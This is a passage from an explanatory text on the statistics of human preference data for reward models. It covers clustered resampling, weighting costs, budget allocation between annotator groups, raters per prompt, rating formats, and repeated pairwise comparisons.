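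Resampling is more convenient for complicated results, such as which response a reward model ranks first. Owen's method draws a new set of annotators from the dataset, with replacement, and separately draws a new set of prompts. It keeps the comparisons in which a drawn annotator judged a drawn prompt. The developer refits the model to these comparisons, repeats this many times, and sees how much the ranking changes. Drawing individual comparisons instead would break up the clusters that share an annotator or a prompt, and make the ranking look far too stable.

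*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) describes a version of the bootstrap that suits very large datasets. It gives every annotator and every prompt a random weight, for example 0 or 2 with equal probability, and weights each comparison by the product of the two. Both versions slightly overstate the variance. The estimate can be up to three times too large if neither the person nor the prompt matters, but ignoring clusters causes a much larger error in data like Netflix's.

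### What unequal weights cost

Weighting annotators to match a population also reduces precision, because the result then depends more on some people than on others. An approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish puts the cost at

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / average weight)²

In the earlier two-group example, 75% of annotators get a weight of 0.8 and 25% get 1.6, so the average weight is 1. Kish's approximation, which assumes that choices vary equally in both groups, gives a design effect of 1.12. This means 1,000 weighted annotators give about as much precision as 893 unweighted ones. Multiplying 1.12 by the design effect for clusters, 4.3, gives a rough total of 4.8, so 100,000 comparisons give about as much precision as 21,000 independent ones.

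Weighting is most likely to be worth the loss of precision when the groups disagree strongly and the dataset is large. In this example, group 1 makes up 75% of the sample but only 60% of the population. If its support for a response is 10 points higher than group 2's, the unweighted estimate has a bias of 1.5 points. With one judgment per person, the weighted estimate is more accurate on average once there are more than about 130 people. If the gap is only 2 points, the threshold rises to about 3,300 people.

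Extreme weights can reduce the effective sample size much more. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 annotators come from a group that makes up 20% of the population. Each gets a weight of 20, everyone else gets about 0.81, and the effective sample size falls to 215. Pollsters often trim such weights. Capping them at 5 and spreading the excess over everyone else raises the effective sample size to 861, but the group then counts for 5% of the total instead of 20%.

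| Gap between the group and everyone else | Typical error with full weights | Typical error with trimmed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 30 points | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |

Trimming helps with the smaller gap and hurts with the larger one. The developer can't tell which case applies, because an estimate of the group's preferences from 10 people is typically off by about 16 points. Trimming also reduces the influence of the people who were hardest to recruit. Recruiting more of them is better than trimming if the budget allows it.

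### Dividing a budget between groups

A developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing the number of people in each group in advance. In the example from the first section, group A makes up 90% of the product's users and group B 10%, and 40% of A and 80% of B prefer the first response. Suppose the product now has millions of users, and the developer has a budget of $20,000, enough to pay 1,000 people $20 each to make one comparison.

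Proportional allocation recruits 900 people from A and 100 from B. Equal allocation recruits 500 from each. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimises the variance of the overall estimate by making each group's sample proportional to

(number of people in the group) × (standard deviation of their answers)

For a yes-or-no choice, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who prefer the first response. That gives 0.49 for A and 0.40 for B, so the best split is 917 for A and 83 for B.

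| Allocation | People from A | People from B | Standard error for all users | Standard error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 1.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Neyman | 917 | 83 | 1.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Compromise | 800 | 200 | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |

Neyman allocation hardly improves on proportional allocation here or in most preference data, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice is between 0.4 and 0.5 whenever support is between 20% and 80%. Neyman allocation also gives the small group even fewer places, because that group's members mostly agree. It becomes more useful when the cost per person differs between groups. The developer then multiplies each group's size by its standard deviation and divides the result by the square root of its cost per person.

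The compromise seems the best choice for most purposes. It loses almost no precision overall and considerably improves the estimate for group B. Like equal allocation, it requires weights in training.

Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread across many types of prompt, no way of dividing the sample among them detects it much better than sampling each type in proportion to its frequency. A short first round to find the most informative types helps only when a few types account for most of the difference. Concentrating on those types makes the sample less like ordinary use, so the developer would need to weight the results to recover the average over ordinary use.

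### More prompts or more raters per prompt

Suppose that support for the first response varies evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, and the developer can afford 1,000 judgments. The variance of the average has two parts, which Miller derives for test questions:

variance = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K)/N

N is the number of prompts and K is the number of judgments on each. In this example, the variance is 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 within them. With the number of prompts fixed, asking a second person about each one reduces the total variance by a third, and adding more people can't reduce it by more than two thirds. With the total number of judgments fixed at 1,000, more judgments per prompt mean fewer prompts and a larger standard error. The standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 prompts judged once each, 2.4 points with 200 judged five times, and 3.2 points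 with 100 judged ten times.

In an experiment with emotion labels, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading a fixed number of labels over many items worked better than concentrating them on a few. The advantage held at all 15 budgets and was significant at 14. Repeating calls to a language model can be wasteful too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that running every test question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and different wordings.

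More raters per prompt help when the developer wants to know what people think about each prompt. If 60% of people prefer a response, the majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer it 65% of the time, barely more often than a single person would. The majority of 25 will prefer it 85% of the time.

Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated this trade-off in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) because no existing dataset has enough ratings to test it directly. They fitted probability distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings from five people for each of 107,620 social media comments. From these distributions they generated simulated human ratings, the outputs of an ideal model that matches people exactly, and the outputs of a slightly distorted model. They then checked whether a statistical test could identify the better model.

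Whether to spend the budget on more items or more raters per item depended on how the models were scored. When the score was the gap between a model's average and the human average on each item, more raters per item were the better choice, in some cases up to about 100. With 1,000 items, finding a significant difference took at least 25 raters per item. More items were better when the score was the number of items each model won.

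*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this to categorical ratings, using five datasets. With 30% noise mixed into the worse model, comparing majority labels on the toxicity data took 2,500 ratings, and one rating per item worked best. Comparing the full distribution of ratings took 1,000, with 120 ratings per item. On every dataset, at least one scoring method needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total.

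These studies probably overstate how much human raters contribute. In the simulations, each model produces as many outputs per item as there are raters, so adding raters also adds outputs, which reduces noise in the models' scores. Developers who can already sample a model many times would gain less from hiring more people than the simulations suggest.

Both studies also treat ratings of different items as independent, even though the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption by resampling real raters. In the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, keeping the batches together raised the budget for comparing majority labels from 500 ratings to 2,500. This effect of clustering suggests that the earlier budgets are too low for ordinary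 annotation projects.

A few raters are enough for some purposes. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. On six datasets with low human agreement, 49 of 55 results were the same with three annotators per item as with ten. The paper recommends using at least 100 items.

A developer training a reward model mainly needs it to predict choices on new prompts, so it makes sense to collect one judgment on each of many different pairs. A smaller test set with 25 or more judgments per pair can show whether the model predicts an even split where people are divided.

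### What more raters cannot correct

Adding raters makes an estimate more precise, but the question they are asked may still measure the wrong thing. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested how much the form of the question matters. They took 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, each with two responses, and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Two people judged each item, both by rating the responses separately from 1 to 5 and by choosing between them.

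Annotators agreed with each other about equally well whether they rated responses or chose between them. But Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the same person's ratings and choices favoured the same response, or both showed no preference, only 60% of the time. The items annotators disagreed on also mostly differed between the two formats, with a correlation of only 0.2.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. That may be true, but two annotators are too few to establish it. Whether two people disagree on an item is largely a matter of chance, which would keep the correlation low even if the same items were always the most divisive. Ten annotators per item would give a much better answer, but they would not show which format comes closer to what people really want, because any bias from the format would affect all ten.

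High agreement doesn't prove good measurement either. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe a study of television violence whose researchers worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend reducing disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions and preserving disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

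### When the same person judges the same pair again

Repeating a comparison with the same person is a poor way to reduce variance, because it adds neither a new person nor a new prompt. But it can reduce a bias that adding more people would not. Gölz and colleagues showed that one comparison per person may not be enough to identify the response with the highest average utility.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* calculates how many repetitions are needed. It assumes that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known consistency β. If p is the chance that a person chooses a over b, the person's difference in utility is

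u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The term pᵏ is the chance that a person chooses a in all of the first k comparisons, and the developer can observe whether this happens. For each k, the estimate goes up by 1/(βk) if the person chose a all k times, and down by the same amount if they chose b all k times. With d repetitions, the developer can estimate the first d terms without bias. The estimate omits the later terms, which matter most for people with strong preferences, so it understates these people's differences in utility.

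The population from Gölz and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows the effect. At β = 5, 19.9% of people strongly prefer a, everyone else slightly prefers b, and the true average advantage of a over b is 0.119.

| Comparisons per person | Average estimate of a's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.103 |

Three comparisons are enough to give the right sign, but the developer would need a very large number of people to distinguish 0.003 from zero.

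The paper proves that the number of repetitions must grow with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility the developer wants to detect, and that this rate is also sufficient. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repetitions. A simpler method, which estimates each person's utilities by maximum likelihood and averages them, can need a number that grows with 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it. That method limits each estimated difference to the range from −1 to 1. For someone whose true difference is 1, random error can only lower the estimate, and averaging over more people doesn't cancel the error. The log(1/Δ) rate treats β as fixed, however, and the table shows that at β = 5 the bias disappears slowly.

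Not everyone has to answer many times. One of the paper's methods draws a random number of repetitions for each person, usually small and occasionally large. It then uses inverse-probability weighting, dividing each later term by the probability that a person reaches that repetition, so the few people who answer many times also represent those who don't. In one set of simulations, people made an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per task, although some needed many more.

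The main practical difficulty is keeping the repeated choices independent. A person who remembers choosing option a the first time may choose it again to be consistent, which would make a mild preference look strong. Spacing out the repetitions should help, but almost everyone would recognise a pair of chatbot replies on the tenth viewing.
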